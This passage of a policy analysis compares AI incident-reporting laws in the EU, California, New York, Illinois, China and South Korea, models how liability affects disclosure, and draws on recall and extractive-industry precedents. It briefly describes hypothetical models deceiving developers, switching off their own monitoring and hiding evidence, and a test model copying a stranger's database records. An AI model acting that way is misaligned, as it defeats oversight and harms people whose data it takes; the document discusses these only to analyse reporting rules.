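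The EU's legal deadline is vaguer, requiring reports "without undue delay", according to the European Commission's *Recital 115* page. The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for its signatories. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They have ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Signatories then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and public databases.

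A company that hasn't signed the Code has no fixed number of days to report a serious incident. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, so it must report "without undue delay" and interpret that phrase itself. The European Commission's draft guidelines on reporting serious incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), don't settle the matter, because they cover high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and expressly exclude general-purpose models.

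For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum penalty would be $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists grounds for a fine, including an intentional or negligent breach of the Act and a misleading answer to a formal request for information. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Commission also takes into account a company's commitments under the Code. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

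South Korea's maximum fine is far smaller. It applies to failures such as ignoring a corrective order from the ministry, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines. China's interim measures set no fine amounts and instead refer to the country's cybersecurity, data and personal information laws. China's strongest sanction is probably the power to suspend a service.

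### Two definitions of an incident

A deadline matters only if the event counts as an incident. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois copied them almost word for word:

- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" that "results in death or bodily injury"
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
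- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

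The EU defines a serious incident by the harm that results. The European Commission's *Article 3* page describes it as a failure or other incident involving an AI system that causes, even indirectly, any of four outcomes: the death of even one person or serious harm to a person's health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

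Suppose that a chatbot's medical advice kills a user in Lyon. In the EU, the developer of a systemic-risk model would have to report it, because the advice led at least indirectly to a death, and a signatory to the Code would have ten days. In California, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it. Nobody stole the weights, one death is far below the threshold of 50, and the model didn't deceive the developer. The only arguable category is loss of control, which SB 53 doesn't define, but most people wouldn't say that a chatbot is out of control because it gives bad advice.

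If hackers copy a model's weights from the developer's servers and nobody gets hurt, California requires no report, because a theft is reportable only if it results in death or injury. If a criminal later used the stolen model to injure someone, the developer would have 15 days to report it after discovering the injury. The theft would not meet the $1 billion property damage test either, because that test concerns damage from something the model does, and SB 53 does not count lost share value as property damage. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a wider definition that includes thefts that damage property, but that definition only helps determine which employees the law protects and does not expand what the company must report.

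In the EU, the theft fits the AI Act's definition only if a stolen file counts as serious harm to property, and a developer could dispute that. The Code settles the question for signatories by giving them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. So the theft of one of the most dangerous objects a developer owns is reportable mainly because the company volunteered to report it. (China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, which aren't specific to AI, give network operators hours to report a serious breach.)

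The third event is a model that deceives its developer during a test. In California, whether the developer must report this depends on what the test was for. If engineers designed the test to see whether the model would lie, and it did, they don't have to report it. If they were testing its coding and found that it had switched off its own monitoring and hidden the evidence, they must report it if the behaviour shows materially increased catastrophic risk, a condition that leaves much to the company's judgement. In the EU, the deception alone isn't a serious incident, because nobody has suffered any of the four harms, though a signatory might have to describe it in its confidential report on the model.

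Each definition therefore covers some incidents that the other misses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of the two laws by Gomez and colleagues, who found different harm categories, no duty to report near misses, and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count. California's deception category comes closest to a near-miss rule because it doesn't require an injury. If a chatbot contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate conversations, California's rule would still treat each death separately.

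### Where the table misleads

The public may learn almost nothing from confidential reports. New York and Illinois will follow California in publishing only anonymised summaries, starting in 2028 and 2029. There are so few frontier developers that officials may have to remove a great deal of detail to keep a company anonymous. A year with no reported incidents could mean that nothing happened, that the definition of an incident was too narrow, or that a company failed to report one.

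Developers may redact their public documents, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

Summaries of risk from internal use are due quarterly by default, but a California developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule and need only notify the state. In New York and Illinois, officials must agree to any alternative schedule.

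The recipient of a disclosure can also change. California may designate a federal rule as equivalent to its own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then complies with SB 53 even if the state never receives a report. New York avoids this problem by requiring developers to send it copies at the same time as they file federally, and Illinois accepts only federal rules that include independent audits. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and all the state laws are vulnerable to federal attempts to override them.

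Two cells understate what officials might learn. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents in all three states. Officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. To show why public reports are useful, Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency room where healthcare providers identified most new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers found others. An outsider is much more likely to notice a harmful chatbot than a theft from a private server, so public reports would help least with the second and third events above.

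The table's entry for who receives disclosures in the EU is also understated. Since July 2026, the AI Office has had exclusive supervision of AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). When a chatbot fails at a company like OpenAI, which makes both the model and the chatbot, one office can now examine both. Providers of high-risk systems under this arrangement must report serious incidents directly to the AI Office, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

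### Headquarters or market

All six laws can apply to companies headquartered outside the territory. New York's covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so either a team of engineers in Manhattan or a customer in Buffalo could be enough to bring a model under the law. Illinois requires large developers to file a statement about their ownership and contacts in order to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and New York has a similar rule. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day in each state.

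The EU's duties begin when a provider first supplies a model for use on the EU market in the course of business, whether or not it charges. The European Commission's *General FAQ* extends these duties to some internal uses, such as processes essential to a service for third parties. How far the duty to report incidents covers unreleased models is unsettled. Whether China's measures apply depends on the service's audience, and South Korea's Act covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market.

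SB 53 has no territorial clause, and its definition of a frontier developer would fit a company in Hangzhou as well as one in San Francisco. But the rules on personal jurisdiction make a developer at home in California the easiest to sue there, so in practice SB 53 works best against California companies, despite having the broadest wording. Its protections for employees also work best within California, since a state's labour law mostly protects people who work in the state.

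A host jurisdiction's rules could still change what a developer discloses worldwide. Companies rebuilt their data systems worldwide to satisfy the EU's privacy law, because running two systems cost too much. Schwab and colleagues describe opposing arguments about whether the same will happen with AI. One is that it won't, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European regulators full documents and others the minimum. The other is that signatories will follow the Code worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market is expensive.

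The second argument is convincing about safeguards, but the first is stronger about disclosure, because a developer can easily vary its documents between jurisdictions. Published documents are the exception, since a regulator in Nairobi or Seoul can read for free a transparency report posted to satisfy California. But that regulator has no right to see the incident report the developer filed with California's emergency office.

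### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries only host frontier developers based elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty such jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. They used California's threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers counted as frontier, relying on outside estimates of training compute up to 30 July 2026. France and Canada were close calls because France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both train general-purpose models, though below that threshold.

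The researchers read the primary texts, including laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills, and coded each relevant provision separately. They sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. When they confirmed that a jurisdiction had no provisions in an area, they recorded that as a finding.

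Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Three quarters of the binding instruments didn't define general-purpose AI. Incident reporting mostly ran through older systems, such as those for supervised firms and online platforms, so it covered the organizations using a model rather than its developer. For example, a bank might have to tell its regulator about a failed chatbot, while the developer of the underlying model had no duty to report it. Outside the EU, none of the twenty imposed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. The percentages are a rough measure of strength because counting provisions gives a short clause the same weight as a major duty, but the absence of binding evaluation duties outside the EU doesn't depend on the counting.

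For a developer based in one of these places, the strongest disclosure duties may all be foreign. This could be true of Tarn, the imaginary company with its engineers in Canada, because the Canadian bill that would have required incident reports lapsed in January 2025. If Tarn's model is large enough and Tarn sells it in New York and Paris, it owes disclosures in both places. Its test incident, in which the model copied records from a stranger's database, would fall outside New York's definition unless the model had also deceived Tarn's engineers. The EU might count the incident as a breach of fundamental rights if the records held Europeans' personal data and the duty covers models still in testing. Tarn would then owe the EU a report, but the people and logs that could prove it had failed to file one would be in Canada.

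## Working out whether liability encourages or discourages disclosure

A developer that is required to report a failure can still decide not to. Silence can protect it from lost business and from lawsuits, because people who never hear about a failure can't sue over it. But hiding a failure can bring its own penalties, so stricter liability can push a developer towards disclosure or away from it.

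### The disclosure inequality

Suppose that something has gone wrong at a developer that does business in several countries. It discloses the failure when

C + ΣD < p × Σ(F + S)

The left side is the cost of disclosing. C is the commercial cost, such as lost customers or a delayed release, and D is the damages that claimants in one jurisdiction win because the developer disclosed. The right side is the expected cost of silence. p is the chance that someone finds out anyway, F is one jurisdiction's penalty for keeping quiet, and S is the damages that claimants there win after the discovery. Σ means adding up the amounts for every jurisdiction where the developer has something to lose.

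The following figures are invented. A developer based in California earns $30 billion a year, and its model has caused financial losses to people who don't know the cause. Disclosing the failure would cost the developer $50 million in business. There is a 20% chance the facts come out some other way. If the victims learn the facts from any source, they would win $200 million in the developer's home courts.

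| Rules | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million fine, no home damages | $50 million | 20% of $1 million = $0.2 million | Silence |
| Fine of 3% of revenue, no home damages | $50 million | 20% of $900 million = $180 million | Disclosure |
| 3% fine and $200 million in home damages | $50 million + $200 million = $250 million | 20% of $1.1 billion = $220 million | Silence |
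| The same, but claimants can't use the report | $50 million + 20% of $200 million = $90 million | $220 million | Disclosure |

A penalty capped at $1 million, like California's, has almost no effect here by itself, while a fine of 3% of revenue, the EU's maximum, easily makes disclosure cheaper. Adding home damages makes not disclosing cheaper, because the developer pays them in full if it discloses and has only a one-in-five chance of paying them if it doesn't. Without home damages, the developer discloses if it thinks the chance of discovery is above about 6%, but with them the chance has to be above about 23%.

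In the last row, the home courts don't let claimants see or use the report. Victims are then no more likely to learn the facts than if the developer had said nothing, so damages add the same $40 million whether or not it discloses and don't affect its choice. The developer only has to compare $50 million of lost business with an expected fine of $180 million. Victims who find other evidence can still sue, but some will never learn that they had a claim.

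Courts could instead make concealment more expensive. In the example, disclosure would be cheaper, even without any protection for the report, if a company caught hiding a failure paid more than 1.75 times the damages an honest one pays. The required multiple rises with the size of the claim. It is about 4.7 for $2 billion in damages, and for larger claims it approaches five, which is one divided by the 20% chance of discovery. American juries can award punitive damages on top of compensation, and a total of five times the ordinary damages would require a punitive award of four times the compensation. *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a US Supreme Court decision, indicated that punitive awards above that ratio may come close to the constitutional limit.

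The chance of discovery also varies a lot with the type of failure. Staying silent about a street accident like Cruise's is risky because it will probably be discovered. A near miss has no victims, so damages hardly matter and the decision to disclose depends on the commercial cost and any fine. Damages discourage disclosure most when people have been harmed but can't trace the harm to the AI system. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved.

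### A report abroad can become evidence at home

In the third row of the table, the EU imposes the fine and a California court awards the damages. Another country's liability rules therefore keep a European regulator from receiving a report.

The AI Office keeps incident reports confidential, but that mainly limits what the AI Office can publish. The developer has its own copy of whatever it sent to Brussels, and in American litigation each side can demand relevant documents from the other. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a foreign law against handing over documents doesn't by itself stop an American court from ordering a party to produce them. The Code says a report is no admission of wrongdoing, which helps the developer a little, but a claimant may only need the report to show what the engineers knew and when.

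The European Commission has faced this problem in price-fixing cases. It cancels or reduces fines for companies that confess, and companies worried that American claimants would obtain their written confessions. Since 2006, the Commission's policy has allowed companies to confess orally, so claimants have no company document to demand. Oral reports would hardly work for AI incidents, because regulators need logs and technical detail.

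The EU could also raise its fines, but in the example it would need a maximum above 3.5% of revenue just to offset the home damages. The effects of a duty to disclose and a right to sue aren't simply additive. In Daughety and Reinganum's model in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, whether mandatory disclosure or liability after the fact is the better policy depends partly on whether the firm faces substantial liability for a consumer's harm.

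Under the inequality, developers whose home courts award little have less to fear from reporting to a foreign regulator, so weak home liability could go with more candour abroad. But the foreign regulator must also be able to collect its penalty. With no home damages, the developer in the example discloses only if the EU can collect more than $250 million, which could be difficult with a company like Alibaba, whose assets are largely in China.

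### Whether to test at all

So far the developer already knows about the failure. It can also avoid finding out.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller that can test its product will decline to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary and testing is cheap, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested its product and disliked the result, so the seller does better to test and publish. When the law forces sellers to publish all test results, a law-abiding seller that publishes nothing must not have tested. Buyers then treat its product as average, so the seller can skip testing without buyers assuming a bad result.

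Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, worked out what happens when testing costs some firms more than others. The numbers below, again invented, illustrate their reasoning. A product does either $0 or $40 of harm to each buyer, with equal chance, and nobody knows which until the firm pays for a test. The firm earns $2,500 if buyers know the product is harmless, $1,600 if they expect the average harm of $20, and $900 if they know the harm is $40.

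- **Mandatory disclosure:** A firm that tests earns either $2,500 or $900, which averages $1,700. A firm that doesn't test earns $1,600. The test is worth $100.
- **Voluntary disclosure:** A firm that tests publishes a good result and hides a bad one. Buyers know that some silent firms are hiding something, so they expect more than average harm from them, say $25, and a silent firm earns about $1,400. A firm that tests earns either $2,500 or $1,400, which averages $1,950. The test is worth about $550.

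A firm whose test costs $300 will run the test only if the firm is allowed to hide a bad result. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers more of the bad results that firms have, but firms learn less about their products because they run fewer tests. Polinsky and Shavell found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they couldn't find a simple condition that determines which is.

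They then added liability for harm. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it was careless. In their model, every firm takes enough care to avoid paying, so the results stay the same. Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm however careful it was. Buyers know they will receive compensation, so they don't need the information, and the two disclosure rules become equivalent.

Neither result carries over easily to frontier AI. Firms in the economic model choose their level of care before they learn how dangerous the product is, so a bad test result can't make them negligent. In a real court, a bad result can contribute to a finding of negligence, because a company that knows of a danger usually has to do more about it. The result on strict liability depends on every victim being a customer who receives full compensation. A frontier model can injure people who never used it, the losses can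 exceed everything the developer owns, and a victim abroad may be unable to collect in the developer's home country. When victims aren't fully compensated, information about the danger matters again.

Developers also have their own reasons to test. A company selling a coding model has to know how well it codes, and largely the same testing shows how well it can attack computer networks. Testing whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon has much less commercial value, so fear of the result could more easily lead a developer not to do it. SB 53 makes such a test harder to skip unnoticed, since a large developer has to follow its published framework, but the developer still decides how thorough the test is.

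### What customers can infer from silence

Customers might punish sellers that don't disclose, even without the courts. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews an argument that the economists Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981. The seller with the best product discloses its quality to stand out. The second-best seller then has the same reason to disclose, and so on, until only the worst seller is silent. Buyers therefore assume that a silent seller has the worst product, and the government doesn't need to require disclosure.

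If this worked for AI, customers would read every missing test result as a failure. But the argument needs strong assumptions, including that sellers know their own quality, that disclosure costs nothing and that buyers understand what silence means. When disclosure is expensive, only sellers above some level of quality disclose. When some sellers haven't tested, a seller with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them, as in the numerical example above.

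Buyers are also less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which one player could choose whether to reveal private information to another. Players revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback. Corporate customers, unlike the laboratory players, can hire experts, but most of ChatGPT's users are ordinary consumers. Daughety and Reinganum found that even a small share of buyers who always assume a product is safe raises profits on both safer and less safe products and weakens the incentive to disclose.

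Companies throughout an industry can also prefer not to disclose. Dranove and Jin mention cigarette manufacturers, which were reluctant to disclose long-term harm even if their own brand was less harmful than others, because the news could reduce demand for all brands. They also mention that a seller with a good score today may fear having to publish a worse one later. An AI developer that reports a new safety test for one model might likewise worry about having to report a worse result for the next.

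Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, modelled companies that risk litigation if they fail to disclose bad news to investors. In their model, this risk leads companies to announce less good news, so a company that says nothing may be doing well. They also argue that stricter law can be an efficient way to get information to the market, particularly when the information is commercially sensitive.

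The argument from silence probably works best for system cards. A developer is expected to publish one when it releases a model, so customers can notice if it is missing or leaves out a test that rivals report. Incidents have no expected date, so a developer that has had none looks the same from outside as one that has hidden three. Any penalty for silence about incidents therefore has to come from the law or from someone inside the company.

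### Ramakrishnan's argument that liability discourages investigation

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026), a law professor at Yale, makes the most detailed case that liability discourages safety disclosure in AI. Ramakrishnan argues that companies already face market pressure not to look for bad news about their products, and that tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, adds to that pressure. A company's own records can help a claimant prove that the product caused the injury. They can also prove that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. So a company may prefer not to run a test or, if it has already run one, not to look further or tell anyone.

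Lawyers already know this pattern from toxic substance cases. Ramakrishnan thinks it may be worse in AI for two reasons. First, regulators can require tests or reports from makers of cars, chemicals and household goods, but AI developers have had no comparable regime. Second, society depends on AI developers to an unusual degree, because a few companies hold most of the expertise and the most advanced models. Some of the gravest risks, such as a model evading human control, are still poorly understood, and if these companies stop studying them, there may be nobody else who can.

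Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would help much, although a company that pays for all harm regardless of care gains less by hiding its carelessness. Proof that the company knew of a danger would still raise punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. A claimant would also still have to prove that the model caused the harm, so the company would still gain from a lack of evidence about causation.

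The article gives the example of a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights publicly. If a criminal uses a public copy in a cyberattack, the victims may struggle to prove which model was used, whereas the developer can log the use of a model running on its own servers. Public release is riskier in this example, but it makes the developer harder to sue. Under negligence, the developer has to worry that a jury will think the release careless. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability removes this worry, because care makes no difference to whether the developer must pay.

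According to Ramakrishnan, the problem affects what developers tell governments and suitable third parties as well as the public. This supports the cross-border point above, because a developer reluctant to create evidence for claimants at home has a reason to be careful about what it writes to any regulator.

The evidence for this argument comes mainly from older industries. A decision not to run a test leaves little trace, so it would be hard to show that fear of lawsuits had stopped an AI company from running one. The article also predates the full effect of the new state laws and the EU's fines, which provide some of the regulation that Ramakrishnan found missing. Still, the incentive seems real, because it follows from ordinary rules of evidence and requires developers only to be about as self-interested as other companies.

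### The case that liability rewards care

A record of testing is good evidence that a company took reasonable care. In 2025 the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. In its answer, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI cites its testing of the model before release and its published safety scorecard. In the cases Ramakrishnan found over a model's misaligned behaviour, no developer argued that the behaviour had been impossible to predict or prevent. Each claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, which would be hard to support without test records.

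Courts already give weight to safety standards in negligence cases, and van der Merwe and colleagues add that breaking a safety statute can be conclusive evidence. As more developers test for dangerous abilities and publish the results, a developer that does neither looks worse to a jury. Publishing also carries some risk, because a published policy can help create a duty of care, as in the *Vedanta* case. But a developer that publishes nothing may still fall short of what its rivals do.

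Kierans and colleagues go further and argue that thorough documentation lowers responsible developers' operating costs. They cite nuclear security research by Decker and Rauhut, whose work with judges, lawyers and insurers suggested that good governance records can significantly reduce an operator's liability and improve its access to insurance and finance. They also point to aviation software, where an industry standard requires developers to document their work and make it traceable throughout the software's life so that regulators can audit it. These examples are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about companies that can choose to keep no records, because regulators in both industries already require extensive ones.

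Lawsuits also bring out information that companies wouldn't volunteer. A claimant who has to prove negligence has to investigate how the company managed the risk, and Ramakrishnan cites research showing that private lawsuits over cars have helped prompt recalls. Some scholars therefore prefer negligence to strict liability, which gives claimants less reason to investigate.

Liability probably encourages some disclosures and discourages others. A developer gains from recording and publishing a test that its model passed, or a danger that it found and fixed. It faces much greater legal risk if it recorded a danger and released the model anyway. Developers under strong home liability would therefore probably publish a lot about their safeguards and little about unsolved problems. Disclosing a problem early can still benefit the developer if it prevents harm. Polinsky and Shavell note that a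 strictly liable firm has reason to disclose even unfavourable information when customers can protect themselves, because it pays less in damages if they take precautions.

### Protecting reports

If developers withhold safety information because they fear lawsuits, lawmakers can limit how claimants use their reports. Confidentiality alone gives only partial protection. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so a claimant can't get one from the state this way but can still ask the company for its copy. US federal law protects railroads' accident reports more strongly, having required the reports since 1910 while barring their use in damages suits. An injured passenger may prove the same facts with witnesses or inspection records, so the railroad can still be held liable.

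The best-known model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to Wei and Heim. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff send reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator can't use the reports for enforcement, with some exceptions.

Wei and Heim doubt that this would transfer easily to AI. A similar scheme for American railroads attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers compete hard, have been reluctant to share technical information, and have almost no labour unions, which help run some of the other aviation reporting programmes. Systems designed for learning tend to need opposite rules from those designed to hold companies responsible, so Wei and Heim suggest that a country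 may need separate ones.

The aviation system also mainly protects individuals from their regulator, while a frontier developer may worry most about a jury. In terms of the inequality, immunity from enforcement removes a regulator's penalty for the failure itself but leaves most of the home damages unless the report is also hard to trace. Such immunity might work better for engineers who want to report a problem without risking their careers than for the company that employs them.

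Another approach protects the company from the lawsuit itself. In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophic harm (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). To qualify, a developer had to have published safety and transparency reports and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass and markedly weak on corporate liability. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which included incident reporting and made developers liable for certain harms to children. That July, Illinois instead enacted a third bill, SB 315.

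A liability shield like the one in SB 3444 would make publishing very attractive. But it rewards the existence of a report more than its quality, and a developer could meet the condition by carefully describing its own strengths. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that even a shield conditional on following good standards weakens the incentive to exceed them, which they think could freeze safety practices while the field is still young.

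Legal protections for incident reports have territorial limits. The EU can promise a developer that EU officials won't misuse a report, but it can't require a judge in San Francisco to exclude the report from evidence. Only California or the US Congress could do that. A host regulator that wants candid reports therefore depends partly on the evidence rules in the developer's home jurisdiction. Likewise, a California rule wouldn't stop a French judge from ordering the developer to hand over evidence under the EU's product liability rules.

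### Requiring tests

Protecting reports does not address tests that companies never run. To address those, van der Merwe and colleagues suggested in 2024 that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, or specify that doing so counts as evidence of care. They also suggested strict liability for certain risks, which Ramakrishnan, one of the three co-authors, now considers an unlikely solution.

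Under Ramakrishnan's newer proposals, a developer that loses a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it hadn't taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or hadn't hired independent experts to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, its directors and senior managers could be personally liable for not hiring those experts. Like the multiple in the worked example, these proposals increase what a company pays if its silence is discovered. They also apply only if someone sues and wins, as the multiple does, and a developer that is already bankrupt can't pay the extra damages. Personal liability partly solves the bankruptcy problem, because the managers would still have something to lose.

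For these reasons Ramakrishnan concludes that liability isn't enough on its own, and that independent experts or officials must have the legal power to check that developers are investigating risks before harm occurs. In 2024 Ramakrishnan had argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. In the newer article, Ramakrishnan attributes the change of view to the emergence of highly dangerous abilities. The EU already requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, while the American state laws largely let developers choose their own tests.

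A legal duty to test also has to specify the test. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers have to show that a mattress resists an open flame for 30 minutes, but they don't have to test whether its smoke is poisonous. AI models change much faster than these products, so a fixed list of tests could miss a new danger within months. A general duty to look for serious risks would last longer, though a regulator would find it harder to prove that a developer had broken it.

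Whichever version a legislature chooses, officials must be able to find out what the developer tested and what it learned. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can do this better than a private auditor because the state can issue subpoenas and compel people to testify under oath. Both powers work best in the developer's home jurisdiction.

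## What multinational companies disclosed when their home law required it

Companies in other industries have had disclosure duties for much longer than AI developers, so researchers can check whether those companies complied and whether disclosure changed their behavior. The most useful cases come from cars, oil and gas, mining and medicine. Some of these duties depend on where a company is based, and others on where it sells.

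### Foreign car recalls

In the late 1990s, treads began to peel off some Firestone tyres at high speed, and the Ford Explorers fitted with them sometimes rolled over. Ford started replacing the tyres in Saudi Arabia and neighbouring countries in 1999, then in Malaysia, Thailand and Venezuela. Firestone didn't recall them in the United States until August 2000, and the American death toll eventually passed 250. Ford told NHTSA that it hadn't reported the foreign replacements because it didn't believe the law required it to. That position had some merit, since the law then mainly required manufacturers to send the agency copies of what they told dealers and owners about defects.

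Congress passed the TREAD Act that autumn, and NHTSA's *Reporting of Information About Foreign Safety Recalls and Campaigns* (2002) put its provisions on foreign recalls into effect. A manufacturer that decides to run a safety recall or similar campaign abroad must tell NHTSA within five working days if it sells an identical or substantially similar product in the United States. The same deadline applies when a foreign government decides on the campaign, according to the text of the rule on FindLaw. The manufacturer must then also send NHTSA the government's decision with an English translation, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). The rule also covers small manufacturers and makers of tyres, trailers and child seats, according to NHTSA's *Foreign Recalls and Campaigns*. It is home law for Ford but host-jurisdiction law for Toyota.

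The TREAD Act also raised the maximum civil penalty from under $1 million to $15 million and added prison terms for misleading NHTSA about defects that have killed or seriously injured people. The best-known penalties since then have mostly concerned related duties. In September 2009 Toyota sent distributors in Canada and 31 European countries instructions for repairing sticking accelerator pedals, but it didn't tell NHTSA about the problem until January 2010. It paid $16.4 million, then the legal maximum, for reporting the defect late. In 2014 it paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal case about misleading American consumers. Honda paid $70 million in 2015, partly for failing to report 1,729 claims of death or injury. NHTSA can clearly punish a company based in Japan, but Honda's omissions had gone on for eleven years.

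It is hard to say how much the duty to report foreign campaigns changed what manufacturers did. The rule applied to all of them at once, so there is no similar group of exempt manufacturers to compare them with.

A legislature could easily adapt this rule to AI. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so the similarity of its foreign and domestic products would rarely be in doubt. A duty to send California a copy of any incident report filed with the EU would also leave the developer little to interpret. The three American state laws contain no such duty. Breaches would be harder to detect, though, because users may not notice that a model has been corrected, whereas Ford's customers in Saudi Arabia could see that they had new tyres.

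### Payments by oil and mining companies

Oil, gas and mining companies pay governments royalties, licence fees and bonuses for the right to extract resources. Campaigners suspected that many companies paid too little, through bribery or legal avoidance. *Voluntary, Self-Regulatory and Mandatory Disclosure of Oil and Gas Company Payments* (Serafeim and Healy, 2015) found that companies very rarely published the amounts voluntarily. The affected companies' share prices fell when governments announced mandatory disclosure, so investors seem to have expected disclosure to be costly.

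The EU passed two directives on extractive companies' payments to governments in 2013, and Canada passed a similar law in 2014. The duties took effect in Norway in 2014, in Britain, France and Canada in 2015, and in the other European countries by 2017. They cover every listed or large unlisted extractive company headquartered in Canada or the European single market. Each year the company must publish what it paid every foreign government, broken down by project and type of payment, unless the total is below €100,000.

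Of the four cases, this one bears most closely on how far home law binds companies' conduct abroad, because coverage depended largely on where a company had its headquarters. Rauter (2020), in *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures*, compared covered companies with rivals from places such as the United States, Australia and China, before and after the rules took effect. The companies compared were extracting the same resource in the same host country in the same year, so a change in the oil price or in local taxes would affect both groups. The payment figures came from annual reports by 13 host countries, in which accountants reconcile what companies say they paid with what the government says it received. A covered company therefore couldn't produce the result by describing its payments differently.

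Covered companies' payments rose by about 12% relative to those of their rivals, and their new investment in host countries fell by 28%. In Africa they also bid for fewer oil and gas licences and won fewer, while uncovered companies invested more. The uncovered companies had been less productive on average, and output per well fell by about 3.5% when they took over a licence. Rauter attributes this loss to the uneven coverage, not to disclosure itself.

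The pressure to change seems to have come from people who read the reports. Companies that activists had already targeted changed more, as did companies with heavy press coverage. Payments to host governments rose by roughly 30% in the most corrupt countries and about 9% elsewhere. However, Rauter couldn't observe bribes, so it is unclear whether companies had been paying bribes and stopped or only wanted to avoid looking exploitative.

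A home jurisdiction can take years to impose such a duty, as the United States did. In 2010, Congress ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, to write a disclosure rule. A federal court struck down the first version in July 2013 (SEC, *Disclosure of Payments by Resource Extraction Issuers*, 2016), and Congress cancelled the second in early 2017. The SEC adopted a third in December 2020. One of its commissioners, Lee (2020), objected that companies could combine their figures so much that the reports would obscure information crucial to fighting corruption. During that decade, American oil companies were among the rivals that had no such duty to disclose.

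Rauter's results suggest that a disclosure law in an AI developer's home jurisdiction can change what it does abroad, even without large fines. They also suggest that rivals the law doesn't cover may gain business, which gives the developer a motive to lobby for wider rules or relocate. A law that requires only documents about a model's safety may put a developer at less of a disadvantage than one that exposes its deals with governments.

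Activists could use the payment reports because the reports named the company and the project. California, however, will anonymise its incident summaries, so readers won't know which developer to pressure.

### Mine safety records in securities filings

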